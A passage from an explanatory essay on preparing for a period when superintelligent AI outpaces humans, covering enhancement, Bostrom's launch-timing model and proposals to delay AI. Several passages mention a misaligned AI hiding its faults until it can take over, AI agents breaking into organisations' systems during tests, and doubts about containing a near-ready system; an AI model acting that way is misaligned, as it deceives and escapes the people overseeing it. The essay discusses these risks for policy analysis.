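Safety also depends heavily on computer security. Eckersley and Sandberg think emulation would be comparatively safe if owners could keep control of their computing power, but could destabilise relations between countries if computing power were easy to steal. A thief who took over a data centre could fill it with copies of a stolen upload. Good security would also strengthen the case for publishing the research openly, so that no single group got far ahead, but openness might be more dangerous if computers were insecure. In 2014 they tentatively favoured openness. That looks less safe now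 that AI agents have broken into the systems of real organisations during tests, although AI can also help defenders find weaknesses.

Trying to get emulation sooner could also help AI developers first, as *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* stresses. And if superintelligent AI exists before the first upload, as the memo expects, the upload won't be the most powerful mind. The first-upload problem is therefore most serious if governments have stopped AI development but allowed emulation to continue.

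### Does the ideal of merging devalue people?

The philosopher Émile Torres, who has written a history of ideas about human extinction, objects to the very goal of creating enhanced posthumans. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru trace that goal, along with the ambition to create superhuman AI, back to twentieth-century eugenics, which ranked people by supposed ability. Torres has argued elsewhere that replacing our species with digital posthumans would be a form of human extinction, even if supporters described it as survival.

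This criticism applies to part of Chalmers's case for integration. He worries that living as AI's inferiors would make human lives less significant, but it isn't clear why significance should depend on rank. Computers have beaten the best chess players since the 1990s, and people still enjoy chess. If a life mattered less because a more capable mind existed, the lives of people with intellectual disabilities would matter less today, which very few people would accept.

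However, wanting more ability for oneself doesn't require thinking less of those who have less, any more than learning to read does. *Positives of a future with human capability improvement over an AI future* supports enhancement largely because its writer is fond of humanity and wants it to continue. Torres's criticism is much stronger against people who think digital minds should replace us, or who would be content if they did.

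Merging might also be voluntary only in theory. If most people merged, anyone who refused would be less capable than their neighbours as well as AI, and might struggle to earn a living. The same essay expresses hope that enhanced and ordinary people would go on sharing laws and an environment. For example, a law that stopped anyone cheating the parents of an enhanced child out of their property would also protect the Amish. Sharing works best while both groups have human bodies and need the same clean air, food and farmland. Uploads would need electricity and chips, and might prefer to use the farmland for data centres.

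## Does planning for the gap make any difference?

Sharing laws with enhanced people, testing AI-designed treatments and deciding who may copy a mind would all take years of preparation. Many people who expect superintelligence think nearly all of this preparation would be a waste. MacAskill and Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, call this the "all or nothing" view. As an argument against planning for the gap, it runs:

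1. When superintelligence arrives, it will be either aligned or misaligned.
2. If it is aligned, it will manage the gap better than any plan people could make today.
3. If it is misaligned, it will take over, and no plan will save anyone.
4. Therefore, only work on alignment makes a difference.

The EA Forum post *We're all in this together* presents about the most extreme version of this view. It argues that money and power are now useful only for influencing whether alignment research succeeds in time. By this argument, even the head of OpenAI will get a utopia not much better than everyone else's if it succeeds, and will die with everyone else if it fails.

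The conclusion follows if the premises are true. But the first premise allows only two kinds of superintelligence, and the second assumes that an aligned AI would work for everyone.

### Cases the dilemma leaves out

An AI that obeyed only a few people, like the ten plotters in the earlier example, might manage the gap well for them but badly for everyone else. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that a small group could seize power with AI that isn't yet superintelligent. Nobody else could later ask a superintelligence to restore the balance, because the group would control the superintelligence too. They expect this danger to come before an AI takeover, since it is surely easier for AI to take over a country with the help of people who already have some power there.

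AI could also be partly reliable. A model can be too unreliable to sell without being close to plotting to take over the world. thezvi reported in *AI #188* that OpenAI pulled its planned GPT-6.1 Astra model because of alignment failures and offered customers a cheaper one.

In his conference keynote *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026), the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan says his team found that the accuracy of AI agents rose sharply over about two years, but their reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. He compares two agents that both get 70 per cent of tasks right. One succeeds on the same 70 per cent every time, so people can safely give it those tasks. The other might fail at any task, so people have to check all its work. If the first superintelligence resembled the consistent agent, it could do part of the work of managing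 the gap, but people would need to know beforehand which part.

A defender of the dilemma could reply that a slightly misaligned superintelligence would hide its faults until it could take over, so it belongs with the hopeless cases. That might be true of an AI with its own goals, but it is less convincing for one that simply makes mistakes. People will probably depend on AI that makes mistakes for some time before superintelligence arrives.

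Several superintelligences might also exist at once, each aligned with a different owner. Suppose two rival countries would both prefer to slow down, but each fears that the other won't. An AI that serves only its own country might correctly advise it to race. Both countries would then be worse off, even though each AI had done its job. AI could also help the rivals negotiate, because two AI delegates could exchange secrets and then forget everything except the deal. But the rivals would first have to agree on delegates they both trusted.

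Finally, some problems will arrive before superintelligence does. For example, AI may be able to distort public debate before anyone has AI that can repair the damage. A reply to the forum post *AI can solve all EA problems so why keep focusing on them* gives a simpler example. Even if AI were certain to eradicate every disease in five years, many children would die of malaria in the meantime, and donations could save some of them.

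### What can't wait for superintelligence

MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that some work should wait. If AI is about to transform drug discovery, searching for new drugs by hand has little lasting value. They also see limited value in preparing now for nanotechnology or technology that reshapes human preferences, though they want a few people to become experts in both.

The earlier formula for research time suggests that people should give priority to unavoidable physical work. If AI will soon think a hundred times faster than people, a year that people spend thinking now saves less than four days later, while a year they spend on unavoidable physical work saves a whole year. For human enhancement, it would therefore make more sense to start tracking the long-term health of people who already have brain implants than to try to invent a better implant.

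Some opportunities also close early. Governments are now setting the first norms for autonomous weapons, and these norms could affect how many drones their armies build later. In 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major new agreements on outer space by about 2027, and noted that the last significant one had lasted nearly 60 years almost unchanged. Rules about digital minds could be even harder to correct. If every AI or upload had one vote, most political power would go to the minds that copied themselves fastest, and those minds could then vote down any reform.

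Other preparations take a long time. Treaties and new institutions can take years to negotiate, and a superintelligence might not speed this up much. Leaders also need time to learn the background to decisions they may later have to make in days. Voters choose those leaders well in advance. If superintelligence arrives in 2027 or 2028, it will come during the American presidential term decided by the 2024 election.

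Some agreements are easier to reach while nobody knows who will get superintelligence first. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the United States and China each promising to respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits if it gets there first. They argue that a country would rather have a guaranteed 20 per cent of all power and resources than a 20 per cent chance of having everything. For illustration, suppose the value of resources to a country rises with the square root of the amount. The guaranteed share is then worth about 45 per cent as much as having everything, and the gamble only 20 per cent. Once one country has won, it has no selfish reason to keep the promise, because it could have everything instead of a share.

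That last point is also the proposal's weakness, because a promise made before the race has to bind the winner afterwards. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that advanced AI could enforce treaties, for example by controlling automated armies that verifiably obey those treaties. But such AI may not exist until the best time for an agreement has passed. The accord that technology leaders signed at the White House this autumn shows what rivals will agree to without enforcement. According to thezvi, it cleared the way for AI companies to agree on safety standards, but it was only "morally binding".

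A plan can also postpone a decision until better advice is available. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest an agreement that nobody will send probes to settle other star systems for now, which would give people time to consult a superintelligence about who should own those systems. Early work could also improve the advice by influencing whether AI advisers flatter politicians or challenge them, and whether they serve a few officials or the whole public. Civil servants who handle sensitive material often can't use the best models, and changing the rules could take longer than building the next model.

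### Should alignment come first?

Good alignment researchers are scarce, and an uncontrollable superintelligence would make the treaties and trials irrelevant. Chris Leong argues in a comment on the 2025 essay *ASI existential risk* that imperfect defences "only buy time". An aligned superintelligence, if one is possible, could do better than any human institution and provide a stable solution.

If alignment is unsolved, though, alignment researchers need time most, which is why Amodei wants AI companies to slow down. Also, if the AI was aligned with the wrong people, Leong's stable solution would leave them in charge.

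The complaint that nobody can do this work well in advance is harder to answer. *We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research* (Dickens, 2025) lists problems that would remain after alignment, including misuse, gradual disempowerment, mass unemployment and the welfare of AI systems. People are far from solving them, and Dickens argues that research won't solve them in time if transformative AI arrives within a decade.

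MacAskill and Moorhouse concede part of this. They imagine all the changes of the past century happening between 1925 and 1935, and admit that even someone trying hard in 1925 could not have foreseen many of the main challenges. Nobody could have drafted a sensible treaty on nuclear weapons before physicists discovered fission.

Dickens's complaint is most convincing for problems that need a new idea, such as working out which digital minds can suffer, and less so for a treaty negotiation or a long medical study, which mainly needs to be started. *Radical Optionality* even treats uncertainty as a reason to prepare. It favours building government capacity that would be useful in many scenarios, because nobody knows what transformative AI will be able to do or which policies will work.

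How much the planning takes away from alignment depends on who does it. A diplomat probably couldn't do alignment research anyway, but a donor has to choose where each dollar goes. The post about AI solving all other problems calls for more money for alignment, but its writer doesn't believe human labour can solve alignment soon and hopes AI labour will. If AI does most of that work, alignment mostly needs computing power, which leaves people free to plan for the gap.

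### Is superintelligence too distant to plan for?

Narayanan and his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor doubt that there will be a gap to plan for. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI to electricity and the internet and reject the view of it as a separate, potentially superintelligent species. They expect AI to transform the world, but over decades.

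They divide the process into four stages. Developers improve the models, companies turn the models into products, early users learn to work with them, and finally organisations and legal systems adapt. The last stage is the slowest. When electricity arrived, factory owners tried replacing the steam engine with an electric motor and leaving everything else where it was, which didn't work. It took 40 years to develop factories organised around the assembly line, along with new training and labour laws.

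On this view, recursive self-improvement doesn't lead to superintelligence, because the main obstacles lie outside the laboratory. A better algorithm can't finish a clinical trial early or forecast the weather precisely a year ahead, since tiny disturbances in the weather grow until they make any prediction unreliable. Narayanan thinks a surprising number of tasks have similar limits. In a 2025 guide to their position, published in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, he and Kapoor wrote that imagining a world further ahead was not "necessary or useful". They argued that people at the start of the Industrial Revolution could usefully have prepared for an industrial world, but that trying to predict electricity would have been futile.

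Their later statements leave more room for planning. In the 2025 guide, they said the framework would hold even if AI improved itself. In July 2026, Narayanan said it would hold "unless and until" something like recursive self-improvement broke the pattern. In September, he wrote that Anthropic's figures on research automation did not show that an intelligence explosion was close, because people would still do the essential work between tasks. But he thought a fully closed loop, in which AI improved itself without people, could break human control. He called regulating such a loop more important and tractable than limiting computing power.

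The computer scientist and writer Cal Newport is more dismissive. *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (Newport, 2026) argues that nobody knows how to build superintelligence or whether it is possible, and that talk of self-improvement lets people discuss science fiction without engaging with the technical obstacles. METR's November report weakens the second claim, since it found that AI was already speeding up AI research at Anthropic. The report does not refute the first claim, though engineers have often built things that nobody knew how to build a decade earlier.

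Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* describes more of the dispute. Garicano and Imas estimate that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an explosion less likely. Dwarkesh Patel thinks AI research resembles mathematics, where AI went from failing to add four-digit numbers reliably in 2023 to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours this year. Narayanan said in July that language models seemed nowhere near the great "Eureka moments" of science. The recent proofs count against that claim, but less strongly because he had already said that AI does best where its answers can be checked.

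If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, much of the planning for a gap will be unnecessary. But their evidence that institutions adapt slowly is a reason to start early, because a government that needs twenty years to adjust can't wait for proof that it has only three. They also say that if their view is wrong, it is more likely to be completely wrong than slightly wrong, which makes planning more valuable as insurance.

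Narayanan and Kapoor do support some preparation. Narayanan told the political scientist Yascha Mounk, in *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, that threats to human existence were a valid worry and that he was glad people were researching them. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), he and Kapoor note that an attacker can misuse AI without waiting for any organisation to adapt. They think restricting access to dangerous models would gain a few months at most, so they want governments to invest now in resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm. This overlaps a good deal with what MacAskill and Moorhouse want for the years before superintelligence. The two pairs disagree mainly about whether to plan for what comes afterwards.

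### What if the gap never closes?

Another objection is that superintelligence is coming but people will never catch up with it. The moving gap would then never end, and there would be nothing to plan towards.

Narayanan thinks this misunderstands human ability. In most tasks, he argues, people's learning and tools limit them more than their biology does. Someone from the ancient world would find us superintelligent, though our brains are no better than theirs. AI is another tool, so better AI also makes people more capable. He believes people who use AI can win a race against AI acting alone if they refuse to let AI run things by itself. He calls the result "co-superintelligence".

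This could keep people in charge for a long time, but the gap in understanding would remain, as it did for the executive with a huge AI staff. Narayanan warns people against using AI as a black box or relying on it for tasks they haven't mastered. That advice gets harder to follow as tasks move beyond what anyone can master.

If the gap is permanent, planning becomes more important, because the risk keeps accumulating. At the invented risk of 2 per cent a year used earlier, the chance of disaster reaches 87 per cent after a century and 98 per cent after two. But if people can halve the yearly risk every ten years, the total chance never exceeds about 26 per cent, however long the gap lasts. A 15-year gap carries the same total risk if the yearly risk stays at 2 per cent.

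A permanent gap rules out plans that depend on people catching up. Suppose a government gives an AI control of its defences against engineered viruses "until people can check its decisions". If people never can, the AI keeps control permanently, even though nobody decided that it should. It would be safer to give such powers a fixed expiry date.

A permanent gap also raises the question of whether to build superintelligence at all. thezvi describes a growing argument over "Handoverism", the charge that AI companies are heading towards handing power to their systems, and suggests that perhaps people should not build those systems if they can't avoid the handover without doing something even worse. Anyone confident that people will never catch up should take this seriously before superintelligence exists, because afterwards it will be too late to choose not to build it.

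### How much a plan is worth

A plan helps mainly in the middle cases, where superintelligence neither solves everything for everyone nor destroys all hope. Its value is roughly:

gain = probability of a middle case × improvement the plan brings in that case

The numbers in this example are invented. There is a 25 per cent chance that superintelligence manages the gap well for everyone, a 35 per cent chance that it is misaligned beyond help, and a 40 per cent chance of something in between. Without a plan, half the middle cases end well, so the overall chance of a good outcome is 45 per cent. If a plan raises the success rate in the middle cases to 60 per cent, the overall chance rises to 49 per cent, a gain of four percentage points. The table shows how the gain changes with the chance of a middle case and with how much the plan raises the success rate.

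| Probability of a middle case | Plan improves it by 2 points | By 10 points | By 20 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 20% | 0.4 | 2 | 4 |
| 40% | 0.8 | 4 | 8 |

Now suppose the same money, spent on alignment, would move three percentage points of probability from the hopeless case to the best one. Planning is then the better use of the money only if the middle cases are more than 30 per cent likely. Someone who puts them at 5 per cent, as a believer in the dilemma might, should fund alignment.

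But successful alignment work might turn a hopeless case into a middle one, such as an AI that obeys only a few people. Half of those middle cases end badly without a plan, so the alignment work gains only 1.5 points, compared with 1.8 with the plan in place. The two kinds of work are therefore partly complementary, and each is less effective if a donor funds it alone.

Someone who thinks superintelligence has only a 10 per cent chance of arriving in time to matter would divide all these gains by ten. That weakens the case for alignment and planning equally. This discount doesn't apply to preparations for weaker AI, which would be useful even if superintelligence never came.

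Narayanan and Kapoor would distrust the whole calculation. One of their 2024 essays, listed in *At a glance*, argues that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to inform policy. The inputs used here are also too unreliable to inform policy or set a budget, but the example still shows where people disagree. Someone who rejects planning altogether has to believe that the middle cases are very unlikely, or that plans hardly help in them.

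Plans can also do harm. A badly written treaty could last for decades, or a law on digital minds could give votes to the wrong ones. If the plan in the example had a two in three chance of helping by ten points and a one in three chance of hurting by ten, its expected gain would fall from four percentage points to 1.3. Planners can reduce that loss by choosing reversible measures, though a reversible treaty is also easier for the winner of a race to abandon.

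## Should humans be enhanced before superintelligence is built?

People could try to avoid the gap by raising human intelligence before building superintelligence. In a 2008 book chapter, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, Yudkowsky expected building superintelligence to be the easier task, because engineers can design a program to be improved, whereas the brain that evolution produced is very hard to modify. If so, AI will come first unless somebody holds it back. He and Soares therefore now propose to begin by stopping AI development.

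### Why smarter researchers might help

Yudkowsky and Soares think alignment is solvable but nowhere near solved. On the website for If Anyone Builds It, they argue that researchers can't yet reliably tell a real solution from one that only feels real. They give the example of alchemists, who thought they were learning to turn lead into gold, which takes nuclear physics, and never noticed how little they understood. Most scientific mistakes do limited harm because researchers can try something else when an experiment fails, but a failed attempt to align a superintelligence could kill everyone.

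Supporters of enhancement hope that people one or two steps beyond Einstein would make fewer mistakes. Einstein worked out general relativity by thinking hard about a little evidence, long before anyone could see its effects on the clocks in satellites. Somewhat smarter people might also get better at noticing when they were fooling themselves, until they expected an idea to work only when it would. That is a lot to hope for, and great intelligence doesn't guarantee it, since Isaac Newton spent years on alchemy.

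Many AI researchers would rather have AI do the alignment research. Yudkowsky and Soares object that an AI able to solve a problem the best human researchers can't solve would already be dangerous, and that people couldn't check its answer. Enhanced researchers would at least start with human motives, although large enhancements might change those.

Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to shut down frontier AI development first. They consider human enhancement the most promising of several things to try after that, but are very uncertain whether it would work. They write that making people smarter than Einstein is no plan for surviving 2028 or 2032. Alignment would take a large number of enhanced researchers years or decades, and even if weaker AI helped to produce those researchers sooner, they would probably fail under the pressure of an arms race. Yudkowsky and Soares say that people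 who dislike enhancement can still support the shutdown and argue about the rest later.

The shutdown matters because enhanced people could speed up AI development as well as alignment. Suppose that, at today's pace, researchers need 60 more years to solve alignment but only 20 to build a dangerous superintelligence. If enhancement doubles the speed of both, dangerous AI arrives in 10 years and the solution in 30, which is still too late. Alignment would be solved first only if enhancement sped it up more than three times as much as it sped up AI development. If AI development has stopped, any speed-up in alignment helps.

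### Would smarter people make AI safer?

Bostrom's principle of differential technological development is to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up the ones that protect people from them. The order in which technologies arrive can matter even if people eventually develop all of them. Air filters that remove viruses, for example, are much more useful if buildings have them before somebody releases an engineered virus. Enhancement is hard to classify under this principle because smarter people could develop either kind of technology.

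Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who works on raising human intelligence and blogs as tsvibt, thinks enhancement would mostly help people trying to protect against dangerous AI. In *HIA and X-risk part 1*, he argues that good outcomes take more understanding than bad ones. Anyone with a knife can cut a patient open, but healing one takes a lot of medical knowledge. People trying to build powerful AI can also learn from each failure, while those trying to make a superintelligence safe may get only one attempt. If making AI safe depends more on foresight than building it does, extra intelligence should help safety more.

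He also expects enhancement to change what people want to build. Smarter AI developers would more easily see that their work could kill them. If many people who were obviously cleverer than the developers agreed that nobody should build superintelligence, the developers would find it harder to keep up their morale. And with millions of geniuses already working on cancer and ageing, there would be less reason to gamble on AI. This last argument is weaker than the others, because companies also want AI because it is cheap and easy to copy, unlike a human genius.

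His shortest argument, a "reversal test", is that making people less intelligent wouldn't reduce existential risk, and today's level is unlikely to be exactly the safest, so making people more intelligent probably would reduce it. The test is useful against a simple preference for the status quo, but its first premise is doubtful when the risk comes from AI. A much less intelligent population might never build superintelligence and would then be safe from it, though still exposed to other risks such as asteroids.

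In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, Benson-Tilsen looks for reasons against his own position. He divides AI research into "Red" work, which scales up proven methods in large data centres, and "Blue" work, which looks for fundamentally new ones. Blue research depends more on difficult ideas, so enhancement would probably speed it up more than Red research. It is also harder to regulate, because a few people can do it on ordinary computers. Politicians and voters, most of whom wouldn't be enhanced, would still need time to understand the danger and negotiate laws, so enhanced researchers might get ahead of the regulators.

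Benson-Tilsen assumes that a government couldn't offer enhancement only to people who promised to work on alignment, since choosing people by their morals would be largely impractical and ethically fraught, and embryo screening is already sold to parents for other reasons. He doesn't believe all the objections he lists, but some give him real pause.

One of the people behind AI Futures Project's 2026 plan for delaying superintelligence is more sceptical. In the discussion below the project's announcement, this author asks what would happen if "superbabies" grew up and raced to build superintelligence, and points out that many people at OpenAI and Anthropic already have very high IQs. A supporter of enhancement replies that most enhanced people would probably want to stop the racers. That may be true, but a majority would also need laws and some way to detect secret work, especially if the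 work needs only a small computer.

Enhancement is also an indirect way to make AI safe. For it to succeed, the technology has to work, enough people have to use it, some of them have to choose to work on alignment, they have to solve it, and AI developers have to adopt the solution. If each of these five steps had a 70 per cent chance of success once the previous ones had succeeded, the whole plan would have about a 17 per cent chance. Working on alignment directly skips the first two steps.

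Supporters of enhancing humans first usually argue that unenhanced researchers may be unable to solve alignment. One supporter suggests that people could be further from understanding alignment than the ancient Greeks were from landing on the moon, in which case a few more years of ordinary research won't help much. The disagreement is mostly about how hard alignment is, which nobody can measure. Someone who thinks good researchers could solve it in ten years has little reason to spend thirty years producing better researchers.

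### What would waiting cost?

About 170,000 people die every day, many from diseases that an aligned superintelligence might cure. At that rate, about 620 million people would die during a ten-year delay. This is the most serious objection to waiting, and Bostrom's 2026 paper on timing focuses on it.

He first compares launching superintelligence today with never launching it. He assumes that people alive now have 40 years left on average, and that with superintelligent medicine they would have about 1,400, because their yearly risk of death would stay as low as a healthy 20-year-old's. If the launch kills everyone with probability *x*, launching gives people more expected years when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any *x* below 97 per cent.

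The result depends on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, so that people had 60 left instead of 40, launching would be worthwhile only if the risk was below a third. Bostrom also notes that most people would refuse a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or killed them immediately, and his later models allow for this caution.

He then lets people wait while research makes AI safer. In the simplest version, the best wait is:

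(1/r) × ln[p₀ × (m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)]

Here p₀ is the risk of catastrophe if the launch happens now, and r is the rate at which research reduces that risk. The yearly death rate is m₀ before the launch (1/40) and m₁ after a successful one (1/1,400). If the result is negative, people should launch at once. The table applies the formula to several cases.

| Risk that research removes each year | 20% risk at the start | 50% | 80% | 95% |
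|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No wait | No wait | 14 years | 31 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years | 15 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |

Long waits make sense only when the risk is high and research reduces it slowly. If research is fast, a short wait is enough. If research is slow and the risk is moderate, waiting lowers the risk too little to justify the deaths that occur in the meantime.

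The enhance-first proposal doesn't fit this table well, because its supporters expect ordinary researchers to make hardly any progress and enhanced ones to make a lot. Suppose the risk stays at 95 per cent without enhancement, but enhanced researchers could reduce it to 20 per cent in 45 years, with about 25 years to grow up and 20 to do the work. By Bostrom's measure, launching now gives people alive today an average of 70 more years, while waiting gives them about 390, even though two-thirds of them die before the launch. Launching now is better for them if its risk is below about 72 per cent. So even someone who cares only about people alive today could support a very long wait, but only if they are about as pessimistic as Yudkowsky and Soares.

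The best wait also varies with age. With a starting risk of 50 per cent that falls by a tenth each year, the formula gives a wait of about four months for someone with 10 years left to live and nearly 13 years for someone with 60. Bostrom adds that sick and poor people have less to lose from an early launch, so giving their interests extra weight shortens the best wait.

Counting future generations would lengthen the recommended wait a great deal. Bostrom deliberately counts only people who already exist, though in a reply to readers he said he wouldn't argue that this is the correct view, or the one he would endorse overall. Suppose a planner ignored ordinary deaths and counted only threats to humanity as a whole, with an invented risk of 0.1 per cent a year. Where the formula recommends waiting nine years, this planner should wait about 38. The model described in *A simple model of AGI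 deployment risk* uses this broader view, and its creator was surprised by how easily accepting a risk of a few per cent could still be rational.

Häggström is 58 and worries that AI will kill him before he turns 65. In *Full speed ahead*, he describes Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. That description fits some of the cases in the table but not others, and Bostrom says the paper doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

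In Yudkowsky's *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, he and Soares reply that rushing wouldn't save the sick and dying, because a misaligned superintelligence would kill them along with everyone else. Doctors can keep developing gene therapies and cancer vaccines without superintelligence, and AI built for narrow medical tasks can help. Yudkowsky and Soares also recommend preserving the brains of people who die in the meantime, in the hope that later medicine can revive them. Nobody has revived a preserved brain, so this is a poor substitute for a cure. The narrow medical AI is more convincing, and it would also favour waiting in Bostrom's calculation. He thinks it might make sense to wait 50 years for superintelligence if people expected treatments within five years that cut age-related decline by 90 per cent.

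### A short pause at the end, or a long one now?

Bostrom sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He would move quickly until superintelligent AI is nearly ready, then pause before using it widely. During the pause, researchers could examine the actual system and use its abilities to improve its safety. He expects them to make most of their progress in the first months, so the best pause in his models often lasts between a few months and a few years.

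That would not help someone who wants to raise a generation of enhanced researchers. Yudkowsky and Soares would stop much earlier, because an AI that is almost ready might already be too dangerous to study. Bostrom's plan therefore depends on people being able to contain the system while they examine it. The break-ins by AI agents during tests in 2026 are a reason to doubt that people can do this.

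Bostrom also lists ways a pause could make things worse. AI research might move to secret or military programmes. Chips and algorithms might keep improving, so that AI advanced abruptly once the pause ended. An international body strong enough to enforce a ban could become oppressive, and a temporary ban could become permanent. He prefers that a leading company use up its own lead by pausing for safety work, since that pause ends when a rival catches up. Such a lead is currently a few months at most.

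Most of these problems get worse as the pause gets longer. If better algorithms halve the computing power needed to train a given AI every year (an invented rate), a training run that takes 100,000 chips in 2026 would take about six in 2040. A ban enforced only by monitoring large data centres would fail long before then.

### Who would delay AI, and for how long?

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), MIRI researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a long halt, overseen by a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would limit the size of training runs, check how members used their AI chips, and ban research that brings superintelligence closer. The ban addresses Benson-Tilsen's worry about new ideas. People could keep using today's safe AI. The halt would last until development could continue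 without the risks of extinction, war and misuse.

On 9 July 2026, AI Futures Project published a more gradual proposal, a detailed scenario called *AI 2040*. In it, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if nobody intervened, but American and Chinese leaders delay it until 2040. AI Futures Project calls this "Plan A" and stresses that it is a recommendation and not a prediction. According to Axios' *First look*, several companies in different countries would improve AI slowly and share everything except their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), which would let outsiders check their safety work. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, summarised by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo describes the aim as roughly a decade of slower, more open development.

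People would still get some of the benefits of AI during that decade. In the group's economic model, the average person becomes about 200 times richer during the 2030s, a forecast that would be hard to believe even without a slowdown. "We're not exactly de-growthers," Kokotajlo told Semafor. Semafor also reports that supporters of faster AI development have criticised the plan and reject the idea that superintelligence will inevitably destroy humanity.

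Some critics who want a slowdown doubt that Plan A would work. One commenter on the announcement imagines an American regulator with 200 staff trying to judge a subtle new training method from India while other complaints pile up, and expects such oversight to slow algorithmic progress by a factor of two at most. The commenter would rather have governments destroy many existing chips, along with the factories and machines that make new ones. This should be easier to enforce than rules about ideas, because governments can find and count physical equipment. One of the plan's authors thinks it might work as well as Plan A or better, but worries that a secret project with 100,000 chips would then have a much larger advantage.

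In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) argues that no one should build superintelligence unless humanity as a whole later deliberately decides to. He thinks the danger comes from combining high autonomy, broad abilities and great intelligence. Companies could still build "Tool AI" that lacks at least one of these, such as a highly intelligent medical system that can't act by itself. He proposes that governments cap the computing power used to train and run AI, make developers of the riskiest systems strictly liable for harm, and require proof of safety before anyone builds those systems.

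Aguirre's proposal would leave plenty of time for human enhancement, but that isn't its purpose. He lists existing limits on human bioengineering among the precedents for limiting AI. If the world followed his advice, it might therefore forgo both superintelligence and enhanced humans, in which case there would be no gap.

Other people want a much shorter delay, or only the ability to impose one. IFP, an American think tank, reports that more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter in July 2026 asking the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. In August, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggested starting with a temporary pause on making the best models more capable. Regulators could enforce it by requiring companies to use all their computing power to run existing models, a stricter version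 of Zuckerberg's proposal.

Amodei, a prominent figure in the industry, supported pacing in his September essay, but the extra year or two he hopes for is far too short for Häggström. AI Futures Project published *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* on 18 November, eight days after its members forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive in 2027. If that forecast is right, governments have less time to agree on Plan A than its creators assumed in July.

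The White House accord is voluntary, so it can't force anyone to delay. IFP wants the US government to use its AI dialogue with China to agree on guidelines and prepare ways to check that both sides follow them. That would be a necessary first step towards a long delay.

### Would enhanced people be ready in time?

A child born in 2027 after embryo selection could start research between about 2047 and 2052. The table shows how old this child would be when superintelligence arrives under different delays. The delays start from the 2030 date in *AI 2040*, so an earlier arrival would make the child younger in most rows.

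| Delay | Superintelligence arrives | Age of a child born in 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2030 | 3 |
| One or two extra years, as Amodei hopes | 2031–2032 | 4–5 |
| Plan A | 2040 | 13 |
| 15 to 30 years, one participant's estimate for strict limits on computing power | 2045–2060 | 18–33 |
| More than 25 years, the aim of a longer pause called "Plan S" | After 2055 | Over 28 |
| The MIRI agreement or Aguirre's proposal | No fixed date | Any age |

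Plan A ends while the child is still at school. Repeated selection in the laboratory would take even longer, since even on an optimistic schedule the first children would be babies in 2040. Reproductive genetics therefore needs a delay well over twice as long as Plan A's to give the children ten or twenty years to work on alignment as adults.

The wait would be longer still if enhancement had to reach most people. One of Plan A's authors estimates that raising the whole world's IQ by three standard deviations, or 45 points, would take at least about 40 years, because most parents would want to see how the first children turned out before doing the same. A small group of exceptional researchers could come sooner, but the argument that a wiser majority would restrain the reckless would then be much weaker, because almost everyone would still be unenhanced.

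A delay to 2040 could help adults who are already trained, if a drug, an implant or gene editing made them much more intelligent. In a discussion about *HIA and X-risk part 2*, one participant argues that brain implants or signalling molecules could in theory work much faster than reproductive genetics, but the evidence for this is thin. A researcher who writes as kman co-wrote a hopeful article about editing genes in adult brains, but now calls it "very overly optimistic" and thinks the method needs big breakthroughs. kman expects adult enhancement to be much harder than genetic enhancement of embryos, which seems quite likely to work within the next couple of decades. The methods that could be ready by 2040 are therefore the least likely to work, since the more promising ones would come too late.

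Plan A's slower AI might change this by speeding up biology during the 2030s. A reader of the scenario complains that it leaves out what companies such as Neuralink would achieve with ten years of help from powerful AI. The author who replied doesn't currently expect implants to raise intelligence by three or four standard deviations, and would probably have written a different scenario otherwise. If AI made adult enhancement work around 2035, five years might be enough for enhanced researchers to improve the safety tests companies run before 2040. Yudkowsky and Soares would probably consider five years far too few to solve alignment.

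A delay long enough for genetic enhancement would also have to survive many changes of government. If an agreement had a 5 per cent chance of collapsing each year, it would last 14 years about 49 per cent of the time, 25 years about 28 per cent, and 45 years about 10 per cent. Destroying the chip industry would improve these odds. The participant who proposed it estimates that countries would need 10 to 20 years to rebuild the industry and train advanced AI again. If rebuilding and retraining took 15 years, the agreement would need to last only 30 years to delay AI by 45, which raises the chance of success to about 21 per cent.

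## What could protect people while AI stays ahead?

If no agreement to delay AI lasts long enough, superintelligence will arrive while people are about as intelligent as they are now. They could try to stay useful by working in teams with AI, or put a guardian AI in charge of holding back further development. They could also spread defensive technology widely and postpone irreversible decisions. None of these would do much against a hostile superintelligence that was already free to act. The guardian would have to stop anyone from building one. The other measures matter mainly if AI is partly reliable or obeys only some people.

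### Teams of people and AI

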